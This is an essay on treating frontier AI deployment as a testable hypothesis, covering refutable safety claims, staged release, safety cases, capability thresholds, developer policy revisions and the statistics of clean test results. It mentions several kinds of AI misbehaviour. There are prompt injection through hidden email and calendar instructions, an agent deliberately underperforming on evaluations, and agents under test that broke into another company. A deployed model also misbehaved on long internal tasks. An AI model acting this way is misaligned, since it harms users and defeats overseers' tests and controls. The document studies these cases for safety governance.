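# Testing, evaluation and correction as rules for deploying advanced AI systems

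## Treating a deployment decision as a test

Developers deploy an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system when somebody judges it safe enough for a particular purpose and group of people. One way to govern that decision is to apply the rules scientists use for hypotheses. The developer states what it believes about the system's safety in a form that evidence could contradict, gives the system to more people only as its observations support the belief, and changes course if the belief turns out to be wrong. These rules have a long history in the philosophy of science, statistics and the study of social policy, and many of the arguments about them predate advanced AI systems.

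A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. While a chatbot might draft a reply to an email, an agent could open the mailbox, find the earlier correspondence and send the reply itself. Deployment means putting a system to real use, whether by the public, by selected customers or inside the developer's own company, so a model used only by the company's engineers counts as deployed. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards work. Safeguards are measures that limit harm from a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use, or restricting who has access.

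In the United States and Europe, the developer usually decides whether to release a model. Its staff run evaluations, sometimes with outside testers, and its managers compare the results with the company's own safety policy. The company's leadership then approves the release, limits it or holds it back. Laws can require developers to test, document and report, but unlike a new medicine, a new general-purpose model does not need a licence.

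### Three norms and one loop

Under this approach, developers should make safety claims that evidence could refute, expand a system's use only as observations support it, and correct what turns out to be wrong.

Suppose a company has built an agent that manages email. A stranger could hide an instruction in a message, such as an order to forward the last invoice, and the agent might obey it. The company claims that in ordinary use the agent will write to somebody the user has not approved in fewer than one task in 10,000. Its testers write hostile messages, the agent obeys none of them, and the company gives it to 500 customers. Each customer runs 40 tasks a day, which makes 200,000 tasks in ten days. If the claim is true, the logs should show fewer than about 20 messages to unapproved people. The company finds 90, and traces most of them to calendar invitations, which the testers had not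 thought to try. It returns the 500 customers to the earlier version, changes how the agent handles invitations, adds invitations to the test, and starts again with a new claim.

The norms depend on one another here. If the company had promised only a "safe and reliable" agent, 90 bad messages in 200,000 tasks might have passed for a good result. If it had launched to ten million customers at once, the same failure rate would have produced about 180,000 bad messages a day. If it had been unable or unwilling to withdraw the agent, learning about the invitations would have done little good. The correction also changes the next claim, which now covers an attack that nobody had considered at the start.

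### Where the norms come from

The philosopher Karl Popper described science as a process of conjecture and refutation, in which researchers propose a claim that goes beyond what they know and then try to show that it is false. A single leak proves that the email agent sometimes leaks messages, but even ten thousand tasks without a leak cannot prove that it never does. Popper applied this approach to politics too, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* entry traces his defence of a free society largely to his views on scientific method. He called the political version piecemeal social engineering. Econlib's *Fine Tuning Policy* quotes his description of a reformer who goes "step by step, carefully comparing the results expected with the results achieved".

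Popper opposed redesigning a whole society to one plan because the course of history depends heavily on what people will come to know, which nobody can predict rationally. According to the encyclopedia entry *Piecemeal Social Engineering*, he concluded that the only defensible reforms are small, incremental ones that people keep amending in the light of experience. A developer is in much the same position, since it cannot know in advance what millions of users will discover a model can do. Critics of Popper answer that small steps can be too slow, or too weak to show any effect, when several institutions have to change together.

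Popper's logic works most cleanly on claims that contain "never" or "always". The email company's claim was about a rate, which one leak does not refute. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics at Virginia Tech, has worked out what makes a good test of such claims. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (Mayo, 2018), a claim earns support to the extent that it passes a severe test, one that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". *Error Statistics versus Bayes Factor Tests* (Mayo, 2025) treats severity as the probability that the test would have turned up evidence against the claim if the claim were false.

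Test results therefore support a claim only if they agree with it and results this good would have been unlikely if the claim were wrong. For example, the email company could plant a known weakness in ten copies of its agent and send them to its testers. A clean report on the real agent is some evidence that it has no weakness of that type if the testers find the planted one in nine copies, but almost no evidence if they find it in only one.

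Mayo also distinguishes a claim that is well tested from one that is probable. If a new model's five predecessors behaved well, it is probably fine too, even though nobody may have tested it in a way that could have exposed a fault. Many Bayesian statisticians, who use probability to measure degrees of belief, would reply that a good track record is evidence and that a sensible decision-maker uses it. Mayo would keep both ideas for different purposes. The distinction is useful for release decisions because a developer's statement of confidence can easily be mistaken for a report of what its tests could have found.

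Severity concerns the test itself, whereas the sociologist Robert K. Merton was interested in the people around it. *The Normative Structure of Science* (Merton, 1942) names four norms that scientists hold one another to: universalism, "communism" (common ownership of findings), disinterestedness and organised scepticism. Under universalism, a claim must meet impersonal criteria set in advance, whoever makes it. Organised scepticism means suspending judgement until scientists have examined a belief by empirical and logical standards. Merton describes this as an institutional duty as well as a method, which matters because rivals and referees then supply doubt, so it does not depend on one researcher's temperament.

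Merton inferred these norms from what scientists praise and condemn, so they describe a moral code but do not prove that scientists follow it. The code has even less support inside a company that judges its own product, because the same organisation makes the claim, designs the test, interprets the results and earns money from a pass. Merton also called secrecy the opposite of the norm of open communication. Developers have a partial excuse for secrecy, since a full account of how testers broke a safeguard would show others how to break it. But a company can still set its criteria before the test and show the results to an outsider in confidence.

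In *Reforms as Experiments* (1969), the psychologist Donald T. Campbell argued that governments should try out a programme, find out whether it works, and then keep, copy, modify or drop it. He thought politics made this rare, because reformers promise success to win support and then cannot risk an honest evaluation. He called such people "trapped administrators". An "experimental administrator" commits to solving the problem rather than to one remedy, and announces, for example, that policy B will replace policy A if A has brought no significant improvement after five years. A company that has promised investors a launch date is trapped in Campbell's sense. It would have less to lose from a bad test result if it had said in advance which results would make it return to the earlier version.

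Campbell's best-known illustration is a crackdown on speeding in Connecticut. The state had a record 324 traffic deaths in 1955 and 284 in 1956, after a year of severe enforcement, and the governor credited the programme with saving 40 lives. Campbell considered other explanations, such as drier weather or wider use of seat belts. Deaths had also risen and fallen every year before the crackdown, and the 1956 drop was only slightly larger than several others. The most serious objection was that the governor acted because 1955 was so bad, and the year after an extreme one tends to be closer to normal whatever anyone does. Campbell still concluded that the crackdown had some benefit, partly because deaths kept falling afterwards, but much less than the governor claimed. Similarly, if a developer patches a model after its worst week and then reports fewer complaints, complaints might have fallen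 without the patch.

Campbell's remedy was to compare places that had started a reform with places that had not. When a reform cannot start everywhere at once, a government can decide by lot which places go first and use those still waiting as a control group. Campbell called this staged innovation, and it is an ancestor of staged release, the practice of widening access to a model step by step. Randomised tests proved more practical than sceptics expected. MDRC's *The Politics and Practice of Social Experiments* describes how support for such tests of American social programmes grew between 1970 and the early 2000s. It reports that early beliefs about what the tests needed, including small scale and tight operational control, turned out to be wrong. The tests were also worth running. *Experimentation and Innovations*, a chapter in a series on statistics, warns that a substantial fraction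 of innovations prove not to be beneficial when researchers test them carefully, and that poor controls tend to make innovations look better than they are.

### Collingridge's dilemma

All of this assumes that people learn about problems early enough to act on them. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the classic reason for doubt in 1980. While a technology is new, people could change it easily, but they don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are clear, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 people could easily have changed the car's design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later everyone could see the problems, but by then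 whole societies had arranged themselves around the car.

Technologies become hard to change because other things come to depend on them. People and institutions adjust their behaviour, and, as the law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out, groups with an interest in keeping the technology form around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe further obstacles that later writers on Collingridge have tended to neglect. Competition narrows the options that firms will consider, experts shield favoured projects from criticism, and large projects with long lead times and specialised infrastructure are slow to change when problems appear. AI seems easy to change in some respects and hard in others. A company that runs a model on its own computers can replace it far faster than a carmaker can replace a fleet. But the data centres behind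 it are the kind of large, capital-heavy commitment that Collingridge distrusted, and once customers have built products on a model, withdrawing it hurts them too.

Each norm addresses part of the dilemma. A developer who makes a refutable claim has to look for a particular harm early, while the system is easy to change. But such claims cover only harms that somebody thought to name, and in 1908 nobody would have written one about lead in the air. Staged observation can reveal surprises while few people are exposed, though it will miss effects that appear only after years or when a great many people use a system. Users also grow dependent on the system while the developer watches. Openness to correction keeps the system easy to change for longer, but it cannot help with a harm that no one has noticed or that no one can undo.

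Collingridge relied mainly on correction. He thought prediction hopeless for new technologies and advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover and correct quickly and cheaply. Croy objects that following this advice still requires prediction. The ability to correct mistakes costs money, for monitoring, spare options and slower growth, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody could know. The money is wasted if the mistakes are going to be trivial, and a less flexible option may be reasonable when a problem is urgent.

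The objection seems right, but it weakens the three norms together less than it weakens correction alone, because a refutable claim is a modest prediction about which mistakes to expect and how often. Croy thinks most technologies lie somewhere between ignorance and full knowledge. His example is the electric car, whose effects were far easier to forecast in 1990 than those of the car were in 1908. A new frontier model is probably similar. The developer can learn a good deal about it from its predecessors, but least about its new abilities.

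### Have the people in the experiment agreed to it?

If a developer releases a system partly to learn whether it is safe, the people who use it are taking part in an experiment. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) compares smartphones, which spread to almost everyone without comparable trials, with a revolutionary cancer drug, which society would insist on testing for about a decade before it went on sale. Ibo van de Poel, the philosopher at Delft University of Technology whose work prompted the comparison, thinks new technologies deserve similar ethical scrutiny. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. By this definition Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles, was experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design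 is not. Such a technology is a social experiment whether or not anyone calls it one, and he asks what would make the experiment responsible.

In medicine the usual answer begins with informed consent, but Van de Poel gives several reasons why this does not carry over to technology. The developer often cannot identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if it could, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to everyone else. The information that a rational person would want before agreeing may also not exist yet. The email agent shows the difficulty on a small scale. Its 500 customers can read a warning and sign a form, but the agent also reads emails from people who have not agreed to anything. The engineering ethicists Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger proposed that a representative group could consent on behalf of people in the same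 situation. Van de Poel replies that requiring the group to be unanimous would bring back the veto, and that it is doubtful whether a majority's agreement would still be informed consent.

He instead derives sixteen conditions from four principles of medical ethics, which he checked against the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American rules on research with human subjects. Seven concern avoiding harm. The experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should monitor the results while respecting privacy, be able and willing to adapt or stop, contain risks as far as is reasonable, scale up deliberately, keep the set-up flexible, and avoid undermining society's resilience. Two more conditions are that social benefits are reasonable to expect and that everyone involved knows who is responsible for what. To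 respect autonomy, the experimenters should inform the subjects, give them some influence over the experiment and let them leave it, and a democratically legitimate body should approve it. For the sake of justice, vulnerable people should be protected, hazards and benefits should be shared fairly, and any harm should be reversible or, failing that, compensated.

The seven conditions on harm overlap heavily with the three norms, and a careful developer could meet many of them alone. The conditions on autonomy and justice are harder to meet alone. A customer can stop using the email agent, but the people who correspond with that customer have no comparable way to avoid it, and when a company decides on its own release, no democratic body has approved it. An honest, staged and well-corrected deployment could therefore still fail a good part of van de Poel's framework.

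Van de Poel leaves it to people's judgement how much such a failure should count. He treats the conditions as duties that hold unless a weightier moral reason overrides them, and he expects people to revise them with experience. He thought that presenting a framework as able to settle every case without public debate would repeat the overconfidence he was arguing against, so he did not intend the conditions as a checklist. The drawback is that a determined developer can nearly always name a benefit that it considers weightier. The condition on democratic approval would take that judgement away from the developer, but he does not say which body should make it for a technology with users in many countries.

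## Stating a safety claim that evidence could refute

The email company could find out it was wrong because it had committed to a number. To make a claim such as "this model is safe" testable, a developer has to name the harm, the use, the user, the level that would count as failure, the test, and how it will respond to the result.

### From "this model is safe" to a claim that can fail

Suppose a company is about to release a general chat model and wants to claim that it is safe with respect to biology. The company first defines the harm. "Misuse of biology" could mean anything from cheating in an exam to starting an epidemic, so the company narrows it to helping somebody produce a virus that could kill thousands of people. This step is easy to rush. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on long experience of checking software for aircraft and other critical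 systems, and report that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to build what the safety requirements specified. The requirements themselves were at fault, as in the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

The claim should also specify the use and the user. The American aviation regulator certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, but it approves software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that it makes little sense to call a component safe on its own, because the hazards are in its surroundings. Our company therefore specifies a public chat window with no special filter for biology, and a user with a biology degree, a small budget and no experience of growing viruses. It makes no claim about a state weapons laboratory, which would need a different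 test.

Then the company decides how much help is too much, since even a textbook gives some help. It decides that the model fails if the share of such people who can complete the laboratory work is more than ten percentage points higher with the model than with the internet alone. To test this, the company recruits volunteers who fit the description and gives them similar work with a harmless virus. It randomly chooses who gets the model and gives them a version that never refuses, because some real users will find a way past the refusals.

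The last step is to write down what the company will do after each result. If the difference is above ten points, it will not release the model until it has built and tested a filter. If the difference is clearly below ten points, it will release the model. If the trial is inconclusive, the company will treat the model as having failed. Developers easily forget this third case, even though it is the most common. The next section covers how many volunteers the trial needs.

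The company can now say, "People with a biology degree and no experience with viruses will do at most ten points better with this model than with the internet alone. Unless our trial shows this clearly, we will not release the model without a tested filter." Somebody who distrusts the company could repeat the trial to test the prediction, and watch the release to see whether the company keeps its promise. Being this precise makes the claim narrow. It covers one harm and one kind of user, so a developer needs many such claims before it can meaningfully call a model safe.

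### What the test takes for granted

The volunteers in the trial perform a proxy task, which stands in for making a weapon because the real task is too dangerous to try. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers generally use such tasks. Developers think of ways a model could cause harm, design proxy tasks for them, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. They hold the model back if it can perform them and infer that it is safe to release if it cannot.

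Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list what must be true for that inference to hold. The testers must have thought of every relevant route to harm. Success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the real task, because otherwise an attacker could succeed without the skill that the testers measured. Elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, must also have been good enough. A model that fails because the testers wrote poor instructions may do much better for someone more patient.

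Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people. The testers then have to be only as inventive as the attackers, and they can give themselves advantages that the attackers lack, such as a model without its safety training. Agents that cause harm on their own are a harder problem, because an agent might notice a route that no human has thought of, or deliberately do badly on the test. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to rule out either possibility at present. They are equally doubtful about tests meant to give early warning. Those tests work only if a weaker ability appears long enough before the dangerous one for the testers to catch it, and nobody can yet predict how large that gap will be or whether it will exist.

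They propose that regulators require developers to publish these assumptions, justify them, and submit the justifications to outside experts. If the experts are not convinced, development of high-risk systems should stop. Given what they say about autonomous agents, this would stop much current work immediately, and many readers will reject the proposal for that reason. But the list is useful even to a regulator who would never order a halt, because critics can use it to find which assumptions to challenge. They add that without a justification, a developer should conclude nothing about a model beyond how it did on the particular tests.

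### Capability thresholds

Many of developers' commitments are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, named in advance, that trigger stricter safeguards or a halt. The thresholds appear in frontier safety policies, in which companies set out how they will keep the risks of their most advanced models acceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company tried it that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve frontier safety policies.

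Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as "if-then". If a model could, for example, assist in creating biological weapons, the company would have to introduce stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, defined the second and third in detail, and left the fourth and above largely open until it knew more. The attraction of this scheme is that a company can decide how to respond to a dangerous ability without predicting when it will arrive, and can do so while no launch depends on the decision.

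OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. The company does not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be the first to reach "Critical". An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The weak point is the phrase "sufficiently minimised". If a company's own managers decide what is sufficient, an outsider cannot show that the company broke the rule, however precisely it defines the ability that triggers the rule.

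Anthropic instead had trouble with the "if". It found its thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected, because models clearly approached them without clearly passing them. Its main example is biology, where its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high, because a model can know a lot of biology without being able to help with a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to test this more directly. The results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

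In these cases Anthropic acted as if the model had crossed the threshold and applied the stricter safeguards, as the imaginary company promised to do. It activated the third level for the relevant models in May 2025 and developed input and output filters to meet it. The threshold therefore changed what the company did, even though nobody could say for certain that a model had crossed it. It was less effective as public evidence. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, and it concedes that its uncertainty is a weak argument for asking others to accept burdens.

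### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It explains why a test result should reassure anyone, whereas a threshold only connects the result to an action. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and carmakers, hospitals and the builders of military aircraft have since adopted it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to advanced AI and sorts the possible arguments into four categories. The simplest is that the system is totally unable to cause a catastrophe. Once a model is too capable for that argument, the developer needs a different one, such as one based on the strength of its controls.

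A safety case supports a top-level claim with evidence and an argument connecting the two. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, distinguish the measured claim from the useful one. In the biology trial, the measured claim might be that volunteers with the model did four points better than those without, while the useful claim is that releasing the model will give little help to somebody who wants to start an epidemic. Inferring the useful claim from the measured one requires an argument about the volunteers, the harmless virus and the version of the model tested, and this argument is often missing. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two.

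Bloomfield and Rushby also ask the people who write the case to attack it. They call each doubt a defeater, and write it as a claim in its own right, aimed at a particular step:

- The volunteers did not try as hard as a determined attacker would.
- The harmless virus is harder to grow than the dangerous one, so the trial hid some of the model's help.
- The company will update the model next month, and the trial will then describe a model that nobody uses.

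Whoever writes the safety case must refute every defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk before the case is finished. The answered defeaters stay on file so that later reviewers can see whether someone has already addressed a concern. This is meant to counter confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider, along with complacency, the main hazard in this kind of work. They also suggest writing a counter-case that argues the system is unsafe.

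A finished safety case should state how safe the system is and how confident its authors are in that judgement. Somebody who is 95% confident should expect to be wrong one time in twenty. Bloomfield and Rushby are pessimistic about how much confidence a safety case for AI can justify. The strongest safety arguments in engineering rest on how a system works. For example, a civil nuclear reactor cannot explode like a bomb because its core does not contain enough fissile material, and this is far more convincing than any calculation that an explosion is unlikely. Nobody understands a large trained model well enough to make that kind of argument, so developers have to rely on random testing, attempts to break the model and similar methods, which Bloomfield and Rushby say "deliver very low confidence". They recommend putting a simpler, thoroughly checked component around the model to catch dangerous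 outputs, since checking a result is often easier than producing it.

Safety engineers also criticize how AI researchers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues say that researchers start most of these cases when the model is finished and argue that it is safe because testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and flying it without a crash is only one of the checks. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company was going to do anyway. They see the same worry in AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that writing safety cases harms how people think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

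The proposed solution is to start earlier. In the sketch for weapons-related knowledge, the developer notes that the training data contains dangerous material and that it cannot remove all of it. It trains the model to refuse, records that this is imperfect, and adds a second kind of safety training. A named person then accepts the remaining risk or spends more on reducing it. This makes it harder to invent a justification at the end. A company could still complete all the documentation without changing what it does, so most of the value comes from the defeaters and from having a hostile reader review them.

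OpenAI has moved towards the earlier start. In August 2026, after agents it was testing had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for good results). Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". An outsider could not have told when that condition was met. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear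 power, because each new level of ability brings unplanned complexity.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the proposal, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically. This last rule is the easiest to check, since the run either stopped or did not. The vetoes are harder to judge from outside because everyone who holds one works for the company (outside review comes later). By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research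 to internal use, and another before it moved from there to the public.

### Navaie's code for safety research

A safety case is only as good as the research it cites. Keivan Navaie, of Lancaster University, wants to set rules for that research before anyone builds a case on it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, starts from the view of Popper and Mayo that a safety claim is a conjecture which has to survive severe tests. From this and from practice in safety engineering and open science, Navaie derives eight principles for researchers:

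1. Register hypotheses in advance, and release code, data and models unless there is a documented reason not to.
2. Report every result, including failures, and disclose funding and conflicts of interest.
3. Match the strength of each claim to the evidence for it.
4. Make the work reproducible, and commission at least one independent and hostile replication of any major safety claim.
5. Keep datasets and models as maintained versions that others can cite.
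6. Make review by people who try to break the result the default, and publish what they find.
7. Keep an up-to-date register of what is still uncertain.
8. Separate speculation from fact, and build in routines that expose bias.

A claim would have to meet more of the code's eight requirements when the stakes are higher. Someone exploring an early idea would need to do little more than label it as conjecture, list the uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, but a claim that a developer uses to justify deployment would have to meet all eight. The code is meant only to let an outsider reconstruct a claim and challenge it. Navaie does not promise that a system that satisfies the code is safe. People can give a capable model a practically unlimited range of inputs, so no finite set of tests can establish how often it will fail.

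To see whether people could apply the principles consistently, Navaie's team scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each principle. A second person independently scored three of the papers, and the agreement score (a weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) was 0.79. That is high, but it rests on 24 pairs of marks, and Navaie presents it only as a sign that the scoring is workable. The eighth principle is also defined inconsistently. In the list of duties it is about bias and speculation, but in the scoring guide it is "decision relevance", which means spelling out what a claim does and does not imply for a decision, so a paper could easily meet one version and not the other. Navaie also concludes that independent verification scored near zero in all the groups of papers, but the table of averages gives it 0.75 or 1 in three of the four groups.

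In a separate pilot, one person scored ten other papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, for five observable practices. Nine papers discussed their own limitations in some depth. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central claim. Nobody knows whether a second reader would have agreed with the scores. With only ten papers, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from zero to 27.8% for independent verification and from about 17% to 69% for worst-case reporting.

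Navaie argues that even 27.8% would mean the practice is not common, which is fair if the ten papers are typical. But the measure is biased, because a paper can hardly cite a replication done after it appears. The pilot therefore shows that these researchers published before anyone independent had checked their central claims, though someone may have checked them since. A developer who relies on such a paper in a safety case should look for a later check, and commission one if there isn't any.

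### Changing the policy when the policy becomes hard to keep

A company that makes a refutable claim can escape refutation by rewriting it. It may have good reasons to do so, since companies drafted the first safety policies in 2023, when models did little except chat. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026. The important change came with version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, Anthropic had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, a pledge that version 3.0 dropped.

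Anthropic gave three reasons. The biology tests had shown that the thresholds were ambiguous. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate now favoured competitiveness and growth over safety. And one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cites a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The company could have defined those levels loosely enough to guarantee compliance, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

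The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It replaces some hard commitments with public goals, and the company will grade its own progress toward them. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models, including any gap between its own measures and those it recommends for the industry. Outsiders must review the report in some circumstances.

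There are good arguments for this. Anthropic announced the change, explained it, and made it before reaching the levels in question. A promise that a company cannot keep misleads everyone who relies on it. Earlier versions of the policy had also warned that Anthropic might withdraw key commitments if its rivals made none, although readers could easily miss the warning and take the policy as a binding promise. OpenAI has a similar reservation in its framework, which AI News quotes as saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

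But someone who had relied on the pledge could reply that a promise to pause matters only when pausing is hard. Competition and reluctant governments were the circumstances in which the promise would have been hard to keep. Ambiguity also doesn't obviously favour continuing. Barnett and Thiergart would conclude that a developer who cannot tell whether a high-risk system is dangerous should stop until it can. Anthropic treated ambiguity as a reason for caution when caution required a filter rather than a pause.

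Some of Anthropic's new goals are also hard to fail. One is to launch ambitious research projects on information security, which the company achieves by starting them. A better goal is to develop a method of attacking its own systems that surpasses the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, though Anthropic itself judges whether it has succeeded.

The three reasons support different changes. Ambiguous thresholds are a reason to improve the test, or to say what happens when it is inconclusive. If some safeguards are impossible, that is a reason to admit that the company would have to pause for a long time, or to give up the promise, as Anthropic did. This seems to be an honest change of mind, but fewer possible findings could now show that the company had broken a commitment.

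In July 2026 OpenAI described how a model working on long tasks inside the company had misbehaved in ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused use of the model, added new evaluations and built a monitor that can interrupt a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only some low-severity ones. Catching known failures is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch unknown ones. Still, the original result continued to count as a failure, and the revised test was harder to pass.

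A revision is suspect if it lowers the chance of failure and the company makes it just when failure is starting to look likely. A useful check is whether the company would have made the same change after a good result. If the imaginary biology company finds a difference of twelve points and then decides the limit should have been fifteen, it plainly would not have. If it discovers that half the volunteers were experienced virologists, it should repeat the trial whatever the first result was.

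### Registering the test in advance

Outsiders can ask that question only if they know what the company planned. Medical researchers address this by registering a trial publicly before it starts, and Navaie's first principle would extend this practice to AI safety. Our company would file its ten-point limit, its description of the volunteers, its analysis and its rule for inconclusive results with somebody who records the date. It could still change any of them, but it would have to do so publicly, give a reason and still report the result under the original plan.

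Outsiders currently depend on what companies choose to show. Anthropic publishes past versions of its policy and, for several of them, a copy with the changes marked. Its list has no marked copy for version 3.0, perhaps because so much of the text was new. Outsiders can use this record to trace changes in the policy, but they can't learn from it what the company expected from a particular evaluation, or how many evaluations it ran before choosing which to report.

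Navaie's registered plan called for at least 30 papers, each scored by two people. The pilot covered ten papers, with one scorer. Because the plan was registered, readers can see that the pilot is only part of the planned study, as Navaie acknowledges. Without the plan, they might have taken the ten papers for the whole study.

The obvious objection is again the need for secrecy, since publishing a test would help attackers and let a developer train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, which would spoil the test. Navaie proposes publishing less at first. A company can announce that a test exists, explain why it is withholding the details, share them with vetted outsiders in confidence, and publish them when the danger has passed. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of the files, which would expose any later alteration without revealing their contents. A committee that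 includes an outside reviewer would approve and sign each restriction, to keep companies from using danger as an excuse to hide poor results.

Registration is also slow, and Anthropic's laboratory trial shows how quickly new models can make a careful study outdated. The imaginary company could register one protocol and reuse it for each new model, changing only what it has to. This would save time and make the results comparable.

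The harder problem is that a company that registers its tests and pays for hostile replications bears expenses and embarrassment that its competitors avoid. Navaie does not expect many to volunteer. Conferences and journals could refuse safety claims that lack a registered plan, funders could set aside 5–10% of their safety budgets for attempts to refute prominent claims, and regulators or large customers could ask for the records. A company could still release a model that failed a registered test, but the failure would be public.

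## How much a clean test result proves

Before the launch, the email company's testers wrote hostile messages, and the agent obeyed none of them. The value of that result depends mainly on how many messages they sent.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a proportion p of tasks, and every test is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. The agent passes one test with probability 1 − p, and n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 in 10,000 and the company runs 1,000 tests, the probability that the agent passes them all and the testers miss the fault is 0.9999^1,000, or about 0.90.

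The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p, conventionally the rate at which n trials would have only a 5% chance of all being clean. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A company needs about 3,000 clean trials to bound a failure rate at 1 in 1,000, and about 30,000 for the 1 in 10,000 that the email company promised.

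The 95% means that an agent that fails more often than 1 in 1,000 trials would show at least one failure in at least 95% of such tests. It is not the probability that the agent is good enough. In Mayo's terms, 3,000 clean trials are a severe test of the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, but a weak test of the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000, because an agent with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would pass 74% of the time.

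A single failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 in 1,000 bound from about 3,000 to about 4,700. Testing for several harms also takes more trials per harm, because each extra test is another chance to wrongly conclude that the system meets the bound. The usual remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance among the tests, as *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) does for programs that draw up shortlists. With ten harms, each test is allowed 0.5%, and the trials needed per harm rise from about 3,000 to about 5,300. Cutting the error allowance to a tenth therefore less than doubles the number of trials, while ruling out a fault ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

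A low failure rate can still matter at scale. If people use a system 100 million times a day, a fault that occurs once in a million uses causes about 100 failures a day. A company would need about 3 million trials without a failure to show that the rate was no higher. Whether 100 failures a day are tolerable depends on how much harm each one does, which could range from a misdirected invoice to working instructions for a weapon.

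### How many volunteers the biology trial needs

The imaginary biology company wants to show that its model raises people's success rate by less than ten percentage points. Suppose a fifth of volunteers succeed with the internet alone, and the model makes no difference. With 50 volunteers in each group, the 95% upper limit on the effect is about 13 points above the observed difference. Even if both groups did equally well, the company could not rule out a ten-point effect. It would get a clear pass only if the group with the model did at least three points worse, which would happen by chance about a third of the time.

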